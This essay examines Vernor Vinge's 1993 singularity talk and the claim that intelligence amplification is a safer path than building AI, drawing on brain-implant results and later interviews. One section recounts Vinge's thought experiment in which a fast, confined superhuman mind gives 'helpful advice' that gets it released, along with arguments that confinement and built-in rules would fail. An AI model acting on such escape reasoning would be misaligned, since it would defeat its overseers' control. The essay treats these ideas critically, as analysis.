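# Intelligence amplification as the safer path in early singularity writing

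## Vinge's 1993 talk and the terms it uses

Intelligence amplification (IA) is the raising of human intellect with tools, computer networks or direct links between brain and computer. It is usually contrasted with artificial intelligence (AI), which in this debate means a mind that people build in a machine rather than develop from a human one. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that either could produce minds greater than any human mind, probably within thirty years. He "had hoped that this discussion of IA would yield some clearly safer approaches", but after setting out his proposals he was sure only that people should consider them and that they might give humanity more options. He added that some looked a little scary on their face. Readers often remember him as more confident, recommending IA as the safer of the two because it keeps people involved.

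If amplification is the safer path, people who fear machine intelligence can build an alternative to it as well as oppose it. If it is not, the money and talent spent on it could bring the danger closer or give great power to a few enhanced people.

### The VISION-21 symposium

Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, including *True Names* (1981), one of the first stories set in what later writers called cyberspace. He gave the talk at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in Westlake, Ohio, on March 30 and 31, 1993. A volunteer group of scientists and engineers at Lewis organised it. They thought that institutions grow too attached to the technologies they have mastered, and they wanted a place to discuss far-off ideas. According to the proceedings, NASA's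 *Vision-21* (1993), they chose four keynote speakers who had each contributed to two fields. The other three were Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had also proposed using tethers for orbital transport; Carol Stoker, who worked on remotely controlled robots and on Mars; and Myron Krueger, a founder of virtual reality who worked on both its art and its science.

Vinge presented the paper as an invited speculator to an audience of mostly aerospace engineers, which explains much about it. He reported no experiments of his own, and nine of the thirty sources he listed are works of fiction.

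The impression that Vinge favoured amplification dates from the first day of the meeting. In a workshop after his talk, he and the sculptor Rob Fisher discussed how artists use powerful computers. According to the notes, Fisher saw this as an instance of the human-machine interface, which Vinge had presented as "an amenable approach" to the singularity. Two other keynote speakers, Krueger and Moravec, were less enthusiastic. At the closing panel the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, suggested to them that computers might be most useful as enhancers of intelligence, with people and machines each doing what the other does badly. Krueger answered that this might be "an intermediate stage", and Moravec agreed. He expected companies to automate themselves completely, from the president to the sales force, and then to compete with one another while humanity lived in retirement on the taxes they paid.

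### The singularity and the routes to it

Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and people have to discard their older models of the future. He argued for it by analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, in which every variation has to be tried out in the real world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials at much higher speeds would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals. It could also make still more intelligent minds, and each step might take less time than the one before.

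The word "singularity" predates Vinge's talk. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported that his colleague John von Neumann had described accelerating technology as approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the event, and without it he foresaw only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

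Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might come about. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. Interfaces between computers and people might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent. And biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Only the first is an AI project in the usual sense. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification. He said little more about improved biology, which later writers often count as amplification too.

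Vinge was confident that the event would happen partly because there were several routes to it, so if one failed, the others would remain open. But the routes are not fully independent. Vinge noted that the networks, the interfaces and the waking computers all depend on better computer hardware. In comments he added in 2003, included in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he conceded that the biological route also depends on it, though indirectly. A long stall in hardware would therefore slow all four.

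He also based his dates on the hardware trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought the range was reasonable.

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the singularity would never happen. At Thinking Machines Corporation's August 1992 workshop, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave the computers short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level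 off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

By 2003 he thought a different objection was the strongest, namely that engineers might have all the hardware they needed and still be unable to organise it. He expressed this as a half-joking law that a software system's maximum effectiveness grows with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. Under this law, each doubling of the hardware's effectiveness adds the same amount to what software can do. Exponential growth in computing would then bring only linear improvement, and there would be no runaway.

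### Good's explosion and the fast dog

The idea of a runaway came from I. J. Good, a British statistician. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intellect far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and he opened the paper with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

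Vinge accepted Good's mechanism but did not find it reassuring. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

He then distinguished two meanings of "more intelligent." Weak superhumanity is a mind of human quality that runs much faster. Strong superhumanity is a mind that is better in kind, though Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what that would be like. To show that the difference is real, he asked his audience to imagine a dog's mind sped up enormously and consider whether a thousand years of such a life would ever produce one human insight. He plainly expected the answer no, though he allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. He thought most speculation about superintelligence concerned the weak kind,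 but that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

### Why Vinge looked for another route

Vinge considered three ways of keeping the Singularity from harming people and gave up on all of them.

One option was to prevent the Singularity. Vinge wrote that if it can happen, it will, even if every government in the world understands the threat and is in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law or custom against it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. Vinge offered no historical cases to support this claim about human competitiveness. The claim is also weakest in the situation he chose, because if all governments were afraid, the "someone else" would have to be a government that cheated or a private group that evaded them all. Either may be likely, but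 Vinge did not argue the point.

Vinge also considered confinement. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) made nanotechnology widely known, had proposed that people could use superhuman devices safely by physically isolating them and examining their results. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house with only limited data access to the outside, and your masters think a million times more slowly than you do. A year for you is about half a minute for them. Over a few years of your own time, he argued, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

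The prisoner in this story is only weakly superhuman, which strengthens the argument, since a mind better in kind should escape more easily. But Vinge's own example of a dog's mind run at high speed shows a limit to the argument. Speed helps a captive only with problems that a mind of its quality could eventually solve, and Vinge assumed that escape is one of them. He also assumed that the captive wants to get out, or at least gives advice that leads to its release.

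Drexler's other suggestion was to build rules into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's laws for his fictional robots. Vinge thought that rules "strict enough to be safe" would make a device clearly less able than unrestricted versions, and that competition among people would then favour the more dangerous models. This argument, like his argument about prevention, relied on rivalry. If governments or companies could agree on limits and check that others kept them, both arguments would lose most of their force, leaving only the one about escape.

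Vinge wrote that the outcome would be "pretty bad" if prevention, confinement and rules all failed. Humanity might die out, but he found another possibility perhaps more frightening. Thinking of how humans treat animals, he reasoned that a world of superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of about human level, as components in larger systems. Some might only process signals. Others might be very humanlike, but with a single-minded dedication that would put a person of the 1990s in a mental hospital, and these might be the nearest thing to humans left.

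Vinge wrote that people could still influence how events unfold, because small things trigger even the largest avalanche and "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions" that make the outcome less hostile. He granted that nobody may know which push is the right one. In 2003 he added that foresight might matter only if the change comes slowly. In a "hard takeoff", the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours. He thought this would be very hard to plan for, and most nightmarish at the end of an arms race between two states, with the equivalent of decades of espionage compressed into the last few hours. A "soft takeoff" takes decades, perhaps more than a century, and leaves time for planning and experiment.

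The paper introduces amplification directly after the avalanche comparison, as a possible push. Amplification has to pass the test that built-in rules failed, because competitors would build unrestricted machines if enhanced people were weaker than those machines or took much longer to produce. Vinge therefore needed amplification to be easier as well as more attractive, and he claimed that it very likely was.

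### Amplification before 1993

The idea was by then almost forty years old. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued for it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He reasoned that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right item from a set of possibilities, and that intelligence tests in effect measure this power of selection. Since engineers already knew how to amplify selection, it seemed to follow that they could amplify intellectual power, as they had long amplified physical power.

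In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J. C. R. Licklider hoped that human brains and computers would be tightly coupled, and that the partnership would think as no human brain had ever thought. To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected "a fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. Based on that estimate, Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

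Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out a practical programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He wanted to help people such as diplomats, executives, scientists and lawyers approach, understand and solve complex problems. He described a whole way of working, rather than isolated tricks, that combined hunches and trial and error with electronic aids and better notation and methods.

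When Vinge reread Good's 1965 paper for his 2003 comments, he found that Good had speculated about a symbiosis of humans and machines as an interim step toward the ultraintelligent machine, and had proposed teams of people and computers at chess. Licklider and Good both thought machines might outgrow this partnership, as did Krueger and Moravec at the VISION-21 panel. Engelbart wanted to make professionals more capable. Vinge went further in 1993 by suggesting that the partnership might itself become the superhuman mind.

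Vinge had been writing fiction about intelligence amplification since he was a student. "Bookworm, Run!", which appeared in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966, is about a chimpanzee whom experimenters have raised to human intelligence and linked by radio to a large database. The chimpanzee accidentally gains access to the main store of United States government data and uses what it learns to escape. Vinge wanted to follow this with a story about the first human to be amplified in this way, but John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, turned it down, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write it. In the 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that science fiction writers in general faced this difficulty and felt "an opaque wall across the future".

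### The versions of the text

The symposium paper is the fullest version of the original argument. A slightly changed version appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a shorter text that circulates online with a note about both versions, is probably close to the magazine version. The 2013 reprint in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* mostly follows the shorter text and adds the 2003 comments.

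Some of the changes concern safety. In the symposium paper, Vinge credited an informal reviewer with the warning that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite", but in the shorter text and the reprint he presented it as his own. He dropped a remark that even an Internet that wakes up along with all mankind can look like a nightmare. He also changed "safe" to "effective" in describing how strict the rules for machine minds would be. All three texts keep the sentence about having hoped for clearly safer approaches and the "alas" after it.

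## How people were to be amplified, and why this looked easier than building AI

Vinge counted every improvement in people's ability to find information and pass it on as, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence. Engineers were making such improvements all the time, mostly without seeing them as a route to the Singularity. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation, even without a network connection, could get the top score on any existing written intelligence test. He wanted researchers to recognise that work on networks and interfaces was as profound as AI, and potentially as wild, and to take on projects they would otherwise pass over. The projects he proposed ranged from software that a computer science department could start writing at once to experiments on animal embryos.

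### Programs, groups and networks

Several of the projects pair one person with one computer. Vinge began with problems that engineers normally leave to the machine, such as hill climbing, in which a program looks for the best solution by making small changes and keeping those that help. Such a program can get stuck on a minor peak, because every small step from there leads down. With only two variables, a person could point to a higher peak on a map of the terrain. Real problems may have hundreds of variables, so Vinge suggested new displays and controls that would let people apply their intuition there too. The person would steer the computer's search, and together they would ideally find better solutions than the program could alone.

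In art, the computer would generate images and the person would contribute taste. Researchers had already built many labour-saving tools for artists, but Vinge wanted to merge human and computer abilities more fully. He praised the work of Karl Sims, whose programs produced variations on a set of equations, displayed the results and let a viewer choose which ones to vary further. He also proposed letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments.

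Decision support systems, which answered managers' questions with advice, were a popular product in the early 1990s. Vinge thought they treated the program too much as an oracle, and wanted the user to guide the program as much as the program informed the user. Portable access required nothing new of the user, since it would provide the same computers and networks without tying people to a desk. Vinge noted that companies were already putting a lot of effort into it because it made obvious economic sense.

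Other projects joined many people together. Groupware, software for teams on a local network, was already on sale, but Vinge wanted its designers to think of the team as a "combination organism" that should be more effective than its members. The members would contribute their expertise, and the software would supply shared databases and something like the rules of order for a formal meeting. These rules might keep the group on its subject and separate what people knew from their egos. Vinge meant this for teams with a common task. He warned that in a political meeting the software would enforce the power of whoever made the rules. The version he annotated in 2003 lacks this warning.

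He expected the most from the Internet, where progress was fastest, and thought it might bring on the Singularity before anything else on the list. Millions of people would contribute what they knew while connections, archives and computers improved. His evidence was Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. He believed that the day's computer systems would break down under their own complexity if the people who ran them could not get help from Usenet's "group mind". In 2003 he asked whether a combination of humanity and its network would be self-aware, and wondered whether intelligence requires self-awareness only within a limited range of sizes.

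The remaining projects connect machines to living tissue. Vinge suggested that AI researchers build composite systems, in which living things would guide the machine or supply abilities that nobody yet understood well enough to build in hardware. When the user of an artificial limb tried to move it, a transducer would convert the nerve's signals into electronic ones that controlled the limb. Vinge liked this project because it had an immediate market and was a step towards direct communication with the brain. Direct brain links would carry messages between a person and a computer without the hands, eyes or voice. In the embryo experiments, researchers would connect an animal's developing brain to complex simulated neural structures. He expected no amplification from these experiments in the first years, but thought they might eventually produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual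 abilities".

### Why building on people looked easier

Vinge thought amplification was very likely a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because in humans the hardest development problems "have already been solved". He did not say which problems he meant, but they presumably included seeing, moving, learning a language and having common sense. Evolution had given people these abilities, and AI researchers in 1993 were struggling to reproduce them. An amplification project can start with a working mind and add to it, whereas an AI project, as Vinge described it, has to work out what people really are and then build machines that are all of that.

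This assumes that people have to understand intelligence before they can build it. That is not obviously true, since evolution produced intelligence without anyone understanding it. Vinge did not hold to the assumption consistently either. Earlier in the same paper, he imagined a machine waking up and surprising its makers, who protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters".

He also assumed that people can add to a mind without understanding how it works. This is true of a workstation, because people operate it with their eyes and hands, which they already know how to use. It is less true of an electrode, because whoever places it has to know something about the surrounding tissue or hope that the brain will adapt.

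Vinge hoped machine intelligence would grow out of human intelligence. He offered two biological precedents, both of which suggest that a new form of life can grow out of an old one by partnership. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that life as we know it began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals. The biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that mutualism, in which different organisms benefit from living together, is the great driving force in evolution. Her best-known example is the mitochondrion, which supplies a cell with energy and descends from a bacterium that once lived independently.

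He rightly called the precedent "conjectural". Nobody has shown that crystal life existed. Biologists accept Margulis's account of the mitochondrion, but her broader claim about evolution is much more disputed, and the annotated version changes "the great driving force" to "a great driving force". Even if both ideas are correct, they show only that such partnerships can happen, not that they are easier than starting again. The crystal story also isn't reassuring about the older partner, because in Cairns-Smith's theory the organic molecules eventually took over and the crystals dropped out.

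Vinge did not want anyone to neglect AI research. He expected advances in AI to be useful for amplification and vice versa, which makes it harder to treat them as separate approaches and ask which would succeed sooner.

### The arithmetic of a direct link

Vinge thought a direct brain link of 100 bits per second might be feasible, because people learn so flexibly that surgeons might not have to pick the exact neurons. Such a link would already be of great use to stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. He estimated that connecting to the optic nerve might allow about a million bits per second.

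A book of one megabyte, or about a million characters of plain text, contains 8 million bits. A link carrying 100 bits per second would take about 22 hours to transmit it, while one carrying a million bits per second would take 8 seconds. Someone reading at 238 words per minute, the rate that Xie and Alanwar (2026) give for non-fiction in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, would finish the book in about 12 hours. The 100-bit link would therefore be slower than reading unless the computer compressed the text first. English is so predictable that a character carries only about one bit of information, so with ideal compression the same link could deliver the book in under three hours.

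Vinge's figure for the optic nerve was cautious. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate, scaled up from recordings of guinea pig cells, that the human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the nerve's capacity at up to 100 million bits per second. They multiplied a million fibres by 50 electrical pulses per second, the most that strong stimuli can sustain, and by about two bits per pulse.

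Vinge saw that connecting to the brain would be harder than getting enough capacity. To use the optic nerve, engineers would have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision, but the brain already has circuits to interpret the signals. It has no such circuits for a channel added to the existing senses, and Vinge thought this made the problem "vastly more intractable". Putting a grid of receivers into an adult brain would certainly not be enough. But if the grid were there while the brain was forming, the brain might grow the circuits to use it, so he proposed the embryo experiments.

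Even the easier task proved very hard. Some implants send signals from a video camera to the surviving cells of a damaged retina. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that after decades of work, every patient with such an implant was still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business.

The claim that amplifying people is easier than building AI is strong for tools outside the body but weak for the high-capacity links that would change the mind most. Vinge's account of the added channel implies this, because it involves changing a brain before birth, which does not avoid the hard problems.

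### What brain implants could do by 2026

Implants that read signals from the brain did much better than those that send signals in. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of daily use, in a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The disease had paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. Surgeons had placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tried to speak, a neural network estimated the intended speech sounds every 80 milliseconds, and a language model picked the likeliest words from a vocabulary of 125,000. Before the implant he communicated at six or seven words per minute, through expert interpreters or a head-operated mouse. With the implant he communicated more than 183,000 sentences over nearly two years and kept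 a full-time job.

The decoder was most accurate when he read prompted sentences from a screen, getting up to 99.2% of words right. He averaged about 31 words per minute with more than 99% accuracy when he tried to voice the words, and reached about 50 words per minute with 96.5% accuracy when he only mouthed them. In free conversation, he rated 53% of the decoded sentences as exactly right without correction.

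Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts* describes a 2026 trial in which two paralysed people attempted 30 different finger movements, each selecting a key on a virtual keyboard. According to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, the faster of the two went from 30–40 characters per minute to 110 with practice, while the decoder's design stayed the same. This supports Vinge's point about human learning.

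Researchers score cursor control in bits per second, which combines speed with precision. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has the highest figures. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) repeats Neuralink's claim that several of its 21 users had passed the 8 to 10 bits per second typical of people using a mouse.

| Task | People | Rate with the implant | Accuracy | Ordinary rate |
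|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech in daily use (Card and colleagues) | 1 | 56 words per minute | 92% of sentences at least mostly correct | about 160 words per minute |
| Typing (Smithsonian Magazine) | 2 | 22 and about 9 words per minute | 95% and 81% | about 27 words per minute when texting |
| Cursor (Card and colleagues) | 1 | 2.9 bits per second | included in the rate | 8–10 bits per second, by Neuralink's figure |
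| Cursor (Tesla North) | several of 21 | over 10 bits per second | included in the rate | 8–10 bits per second |

The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* is the source for the ordinary rate of speech, and it puts smartphone typing at 36 words per minute. Decoders have gone faster than 56 words per minute, but with more mistakes. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* cites one patient who reached 78 words per minute with a quarter of the words wrong.

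These implants restore lost abilities. The man with ALS speaks about eight times faster than before but at about a third of the normal rate. Only Neuralink's figure is above normal, and only slightly, for moving a cursor. That comparison also depends on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* used a different task and measured about 5 to 6 bits per second for an ordinary mouse and less than half a bit per second for a sensor that needs no surgery.

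Current speech implants also work in one direction only and send nothing back to the brain. Vinge's amplified person would need traffic both ways.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that better electrodes will do little to change this, because the limit is in the person, not the connection. They estimate that human behaviour as a whole carries about 10 bits per second. One makes such an estimate by counting the actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that do not matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. A very good typist types 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second, which at one bit per character is 10 bits per second.

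Zheng and Meister argue that slow fingers don't explain the typist's low rate, because people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded take in information at a similar rate with hardly any movement. In one record of 12.78 seconds, the solver studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2 to the power of 65 possible arrangements, so the solver took in 65 bits in that time, or nearly 12 bits per second. Competitors who memorise a shuffled pack of cards reach about 18. The figure of 10 is a rough centre for the survey's results, which range from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. These differences are small compared with the roughly one billion bits per second that the senses take in.

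This would mean that Vinge's fast link could deliver the book in 8 seconds, but the reader would still need hours to take it in. The optic nerve already has far more capacity than people can consciously use. Zheng and Meister draw the same conclusion about Neuralink, which Musk has said is meant to provide a connection fast enough for people to live in symbiosis with AI. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

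The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think accounts for most of the information a person handles. Xie and Alanwar, who report the objection, still use the figure for language, reading and deliberate choice. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that even a crude description of posture, with 14 groups of joints in ten possible positions each and ten updates per second, takes about 465 bits per second. Reaching that rate would require all the joints to move independently, but in practice they move together. Zheng and Meister also count only the differences that change the outcome of a task.

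Neither reply does much to support amplification as Vinge imagined it, because he wanted to speed up thought and communication, and the critics don't challenge the limit on those. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around it.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more cautious. Every measurement so far comes from people acting through ordinary bodies, so a faster stream of thought might exist in the brain undetected. Jiang doubts that it would be faster by orders of magnitude, and separates three quantities that people often confuse: how many signals a device can record, how much a computer can decode from them, and how much the person can recognise and approve as something they mean to say. More electrodes increase what a device records but do less for what a person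 can approve, because a decoder that picks up half-formed or suppressed words still has to wait for the person to choose among them. Hardware records therefore need careful interpretation. Paradromics reports more than 200 bits per second for its device in a benchmark test, but that figure measures the connection's capacity, not the speed of anyone's thought.

The estimate comes from studies of people whose brains developed in the usual way. Vinge also proposed growing brains with the extra channel already in place, and it is unknown whether such brains would have the same limit.

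### How the forecast fared

The parts of Vinge's list that came true are the ones that don't alter the brain. Portable access is now universal in rich countries and common elsewhere. The Internet became the joint tool he expected, though it has not become a single mind, with or without its users. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) called people plus the cloud evidence of "radical intellectual change" in human culture. He also saw a limit, since the human side could never have more than a few billion members, while the machines had much more room to grow.

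Two-way decision support also arrived, but through AI. People now correct and direct conversational AI systems much as Vinge wanted managers to guide their software.

Brain links did not prove to be the easier road to superhuman intelligence, as claimed for amplification. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. No implant has given anyone a comparable intellectual gain, and the best implants rely on AI. Card and colleagues got their highest accuracy after switching to a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

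Vinge's argument went wrong mainly in assuming that developers would have to find out what people really are before they could build AI. Instead, they trained large neural networks on human writing, and the networks acquired many human abilities that nobody knew how to program. In a sense this also built on what evolution had already solved, but it used what people had written rather than the people themselves. Much of that writing came from the Internet, which Vinge had listed as a form of amplification.

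Amplification through outside tools has made great progress if it includes people using AI systems. But then it advances only as fast as AI does, so it cannot be a shortcut past AI. In 2010 Vinge borrowed a description of this kind of partnership from the science fiction writer David Brin, in which the computer would be a "neo-neocortex" that supplies processing power and the human would supply desires and goals. Ten bits per second may be plenty for setting goals, but the machine would do most of the thinking.

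## Why keeping people involved was expected to be safer

A partnership in which the computer does most of the thinking could still be safer than a computer on its own, provided the person can steer it. Vinge gave the argument for this in parts over about twenty-five years, sometimes as his own view and sometimes as other people's.

### From one sentence to a case

In 1993 Vinge made the argument in a single bracketed sentence, saying he hoped for safer approaches because IA "allows our participation" in a kind of transcendence. He did not say why participation should make it less dangerous. Participation can also appeal for reasons unrelated to safety, and earlier in the paper he imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities and remarked that one of his own wishes might be to become such a being.

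He came closer to a reason when he imagined a Singularity tailored to people's most extravagant hopes. In it, humans would become their own successors, and "whatever injustice occurs would be tempered by our knowledge of our roots". Presumably he meant that beings who had once been human would remember it and treat ordinary people better. This was a wish, not a forecast, and he expected some injustice even if it came true. For people who stayed as they were, he hoped for benign treatment, perhaps with the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves, so even in his best case they might not actually be in charge.

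Vinge made a fuller case in September 2005 at Accelerating Change, a Stanford University conference on AI and intelligence amplification (IA). KurzweilAI's *Accelerating Change 2005 focuses on AI and IA* (2005) announced that he would describe strategies for avoiding a disruptive "hard takeoff". In his notes for the talk, Vinge (2005) again called banning research futile. He then gave three reasons why IA had an "intuitive attractiveness", both by itself and combined with the other paths.

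One argument for amplification was that thousands of researchers were already working on it, many of whom never thought about the Singularity. This makes amplification practical, since nobody has to start a movement or pass a law, but it doesn't make it safe, because people who never think about the Singularity are not trying to make it go well. The argument also doesn't favour amplification over AI, since in 2010 Vinge made the same point about all the paths together, which he estimated involved hundreds of thousands of serious researchers.

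He also thought amplification might let researchers "keep up" as events moved towards the runaway. He conceded that this might not slow the transition, but hoped people could give some thought to what was happening and keep some control over it. He had in mind the researchers here, not the public.

Vinge's remaining reason was that amplification and the Internet together might let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow events and provide "safe counsel". He explained why he trusted them in a 2008 interview, which the technologist David Orban published after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024). He said that hundreds of millions of people were already connected, that almost all of them had goodwill, and that together they had more wisdom and intelligence than any elite. In his view, if governments tried to suppress the technology, it would end up with elites or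 the military, and self-appointed experts would do the planning.

Advice protects people only if those running the research follow it, and Vinge described no way to make them. The closest he came was saying in the same interview that free markets let people vote with their own resources. But he also thought economic competition was one reason nobody could stop the Singularity, so it is odd to rely on markets for caution.

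### The comforting path

Vinge (2010) attributed the strongest version of the argument to others. He told a conference on applications of AI that many Singularity enthusiasts regarded amplification as "a safe and comforting path". They reasoned that if people became smarter as events sped up, the Singularity might be as transparent and navigable as past technological revolutions.

This idea is older than the 1993 paper. Vinge told Orban that he had used the word "singularity" on a panel at a 1982 AI conference, where he first met Moravec. Moravec agreed with everything except the word. He said the transition would be smooth and quite clear to someone taking part, and added, "I intend to ride that curve". In 2008, Vinge still believed that people could no more understand superhuman minds than a goldfish could understand an interview, but he allowed that this might not matter if people became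 smarter on the way.

He gave an example in an interview with Richard Marshall for the magazine 3:AM, in 2011 or later. If the Singularity grew out of amplification, you might wake up one morning with a proof of the Riemann conjecture, a famous problem then unsolved. The proof would seem as obvious as balancing your chequebook had seemed a few weeks before.

Someone who understands what is happening is better able to avoid harm, but may still be unable to prevent it. Many people understood the power loom and still lost their livelihoods to it. Also, only people who have been amplified gain this understanding. An amplified person's proof is as hard for an unamplified neighbour to follow as a machine's would be.

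Vinge was less confident than the enthusiasts that amplification would be safe. He said in 2010 that abrupt, extreme amplification would not be especially safe because humans are naturally "bloody-minded", but added that it could happen gradually.

### What the human part contributes

In Brin's picture of the neo-neocortex, which Vinge used in the same talk, people contribute "desire, setting goals and aims". Vinge had given them a larger role in 1993, when the human partner also supplied intuition and taste. By 2008 he was assigning some of the intuition to the computer. In his essay for an IEEE Spectrum special report, Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), he imagined a head-up display that combined Internet search with mathematical and modelling software to give the wearer "a kind of synthetic intuition" about the surroundings.

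That may be enough for safety if the computer has no aims of its own. Such a neo-neocortex would have no reason to escape, unlike the prisoner in Vinge's argument against confinement. The danger would then come from the person's aims, or from the person's failure to see what a plan involves. For example, someone who asks for a cure for a disease might receive a plan too complicated to understand. They would have set the goal, but they couldn't tell whether the plan included a step they would have refused.

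Brin's picture therefore depends on engineers being able to build great processing power without giving it goals. Vinge did not discuss whether they could. If they can do this for a device attached to a brain, they might also be able to do it for a standalone machine. Attaching the machine to a person would then add less safety than it seems to.

### Three meanings of "in the loop"

The argument is usually summarized as saying that amplification keeps people "in the loop". This can mean that people take part, keep control, or pass on human motives to whatever comes after them. Vinge expressed all three hopes in the interview with Marshall. He said amplification attracts many people because "we ourselves can remain active players". Later he said the great virtue of amplification, improved biology and the Internet is that they give humans "a means of guiding the transition" and of ensuring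 that both physical humans and "minds of a human kind" survive.

Taking part means that people's actions still affect what happens. This is the easiest kind of involvement to achieve and protects people least. Vinge feared that human-level minds would become components of larger systems. Such minds would take part constantly, but they would not be safe.

People who keep control can choose the direction of events and stop or reverse a step that goes wrong. Vinge rarely promised this much. In 2005 he spoke of "some" control, in 2010 of people being able to keep up with early events and "perhaps even influence them", and he told Marshall that people could "guide or at least influence the outcomes". Marshall asked why superintelligent humans would not shut the machines down whenever they seemed about to rise. Vinge answered that this might be possible but very difficult, for some of the same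 reasons that ordinary humans could not do it.

Even if people lost control of their successors, those successors might also treat everyone well if they had grown out of people and still cared about roughly what decent people care about. Vinge expressed this hope in his 1993 remark about remembering our roots. He returned to it in Think:Act Magazine's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), saying that a superintelligence produced by amplification "could still be us (and so it's time to think about being nice)". The words in brackets are a warning as well as a joke, because successors can inherit bad motives as easily as good ones.

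### The argument in four premises

Put together, Vinge's remarks suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Amplified people keep pace with machines.
2. Their motives are humane.
3. Those motives survive the change.
4. The change is gradual and widely shared.

The conclusion is that a Singularity reached through amplification is less likely to harm people than one reached through machines built separately. The argument needs more or fewer of the premises depending on what "in the loop" means.

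| Meaning | People keep pace | Motives are humane | Motives survive | Change is gradual and shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed only if most people are to take part |
| Keeping control | Needed | Needed for the control to be safe | Needed for it to stay safe | Needed, so that people have time to correct mistakes |
| Passing on motives | Needed until minds that grew out of people are well established | Needed | Needed | Helpful, because people can notice bad motives early |

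Humane motives matter to every version of the argument that concludes amplification is safer, even where people could stay involved without them. A cruel person who keeps up with the machines is still involved, and may also be in control. People's motives do not have to be perfect. Amplified people need only be more humane than machines would be, though Vinge himself was not sure they would be.

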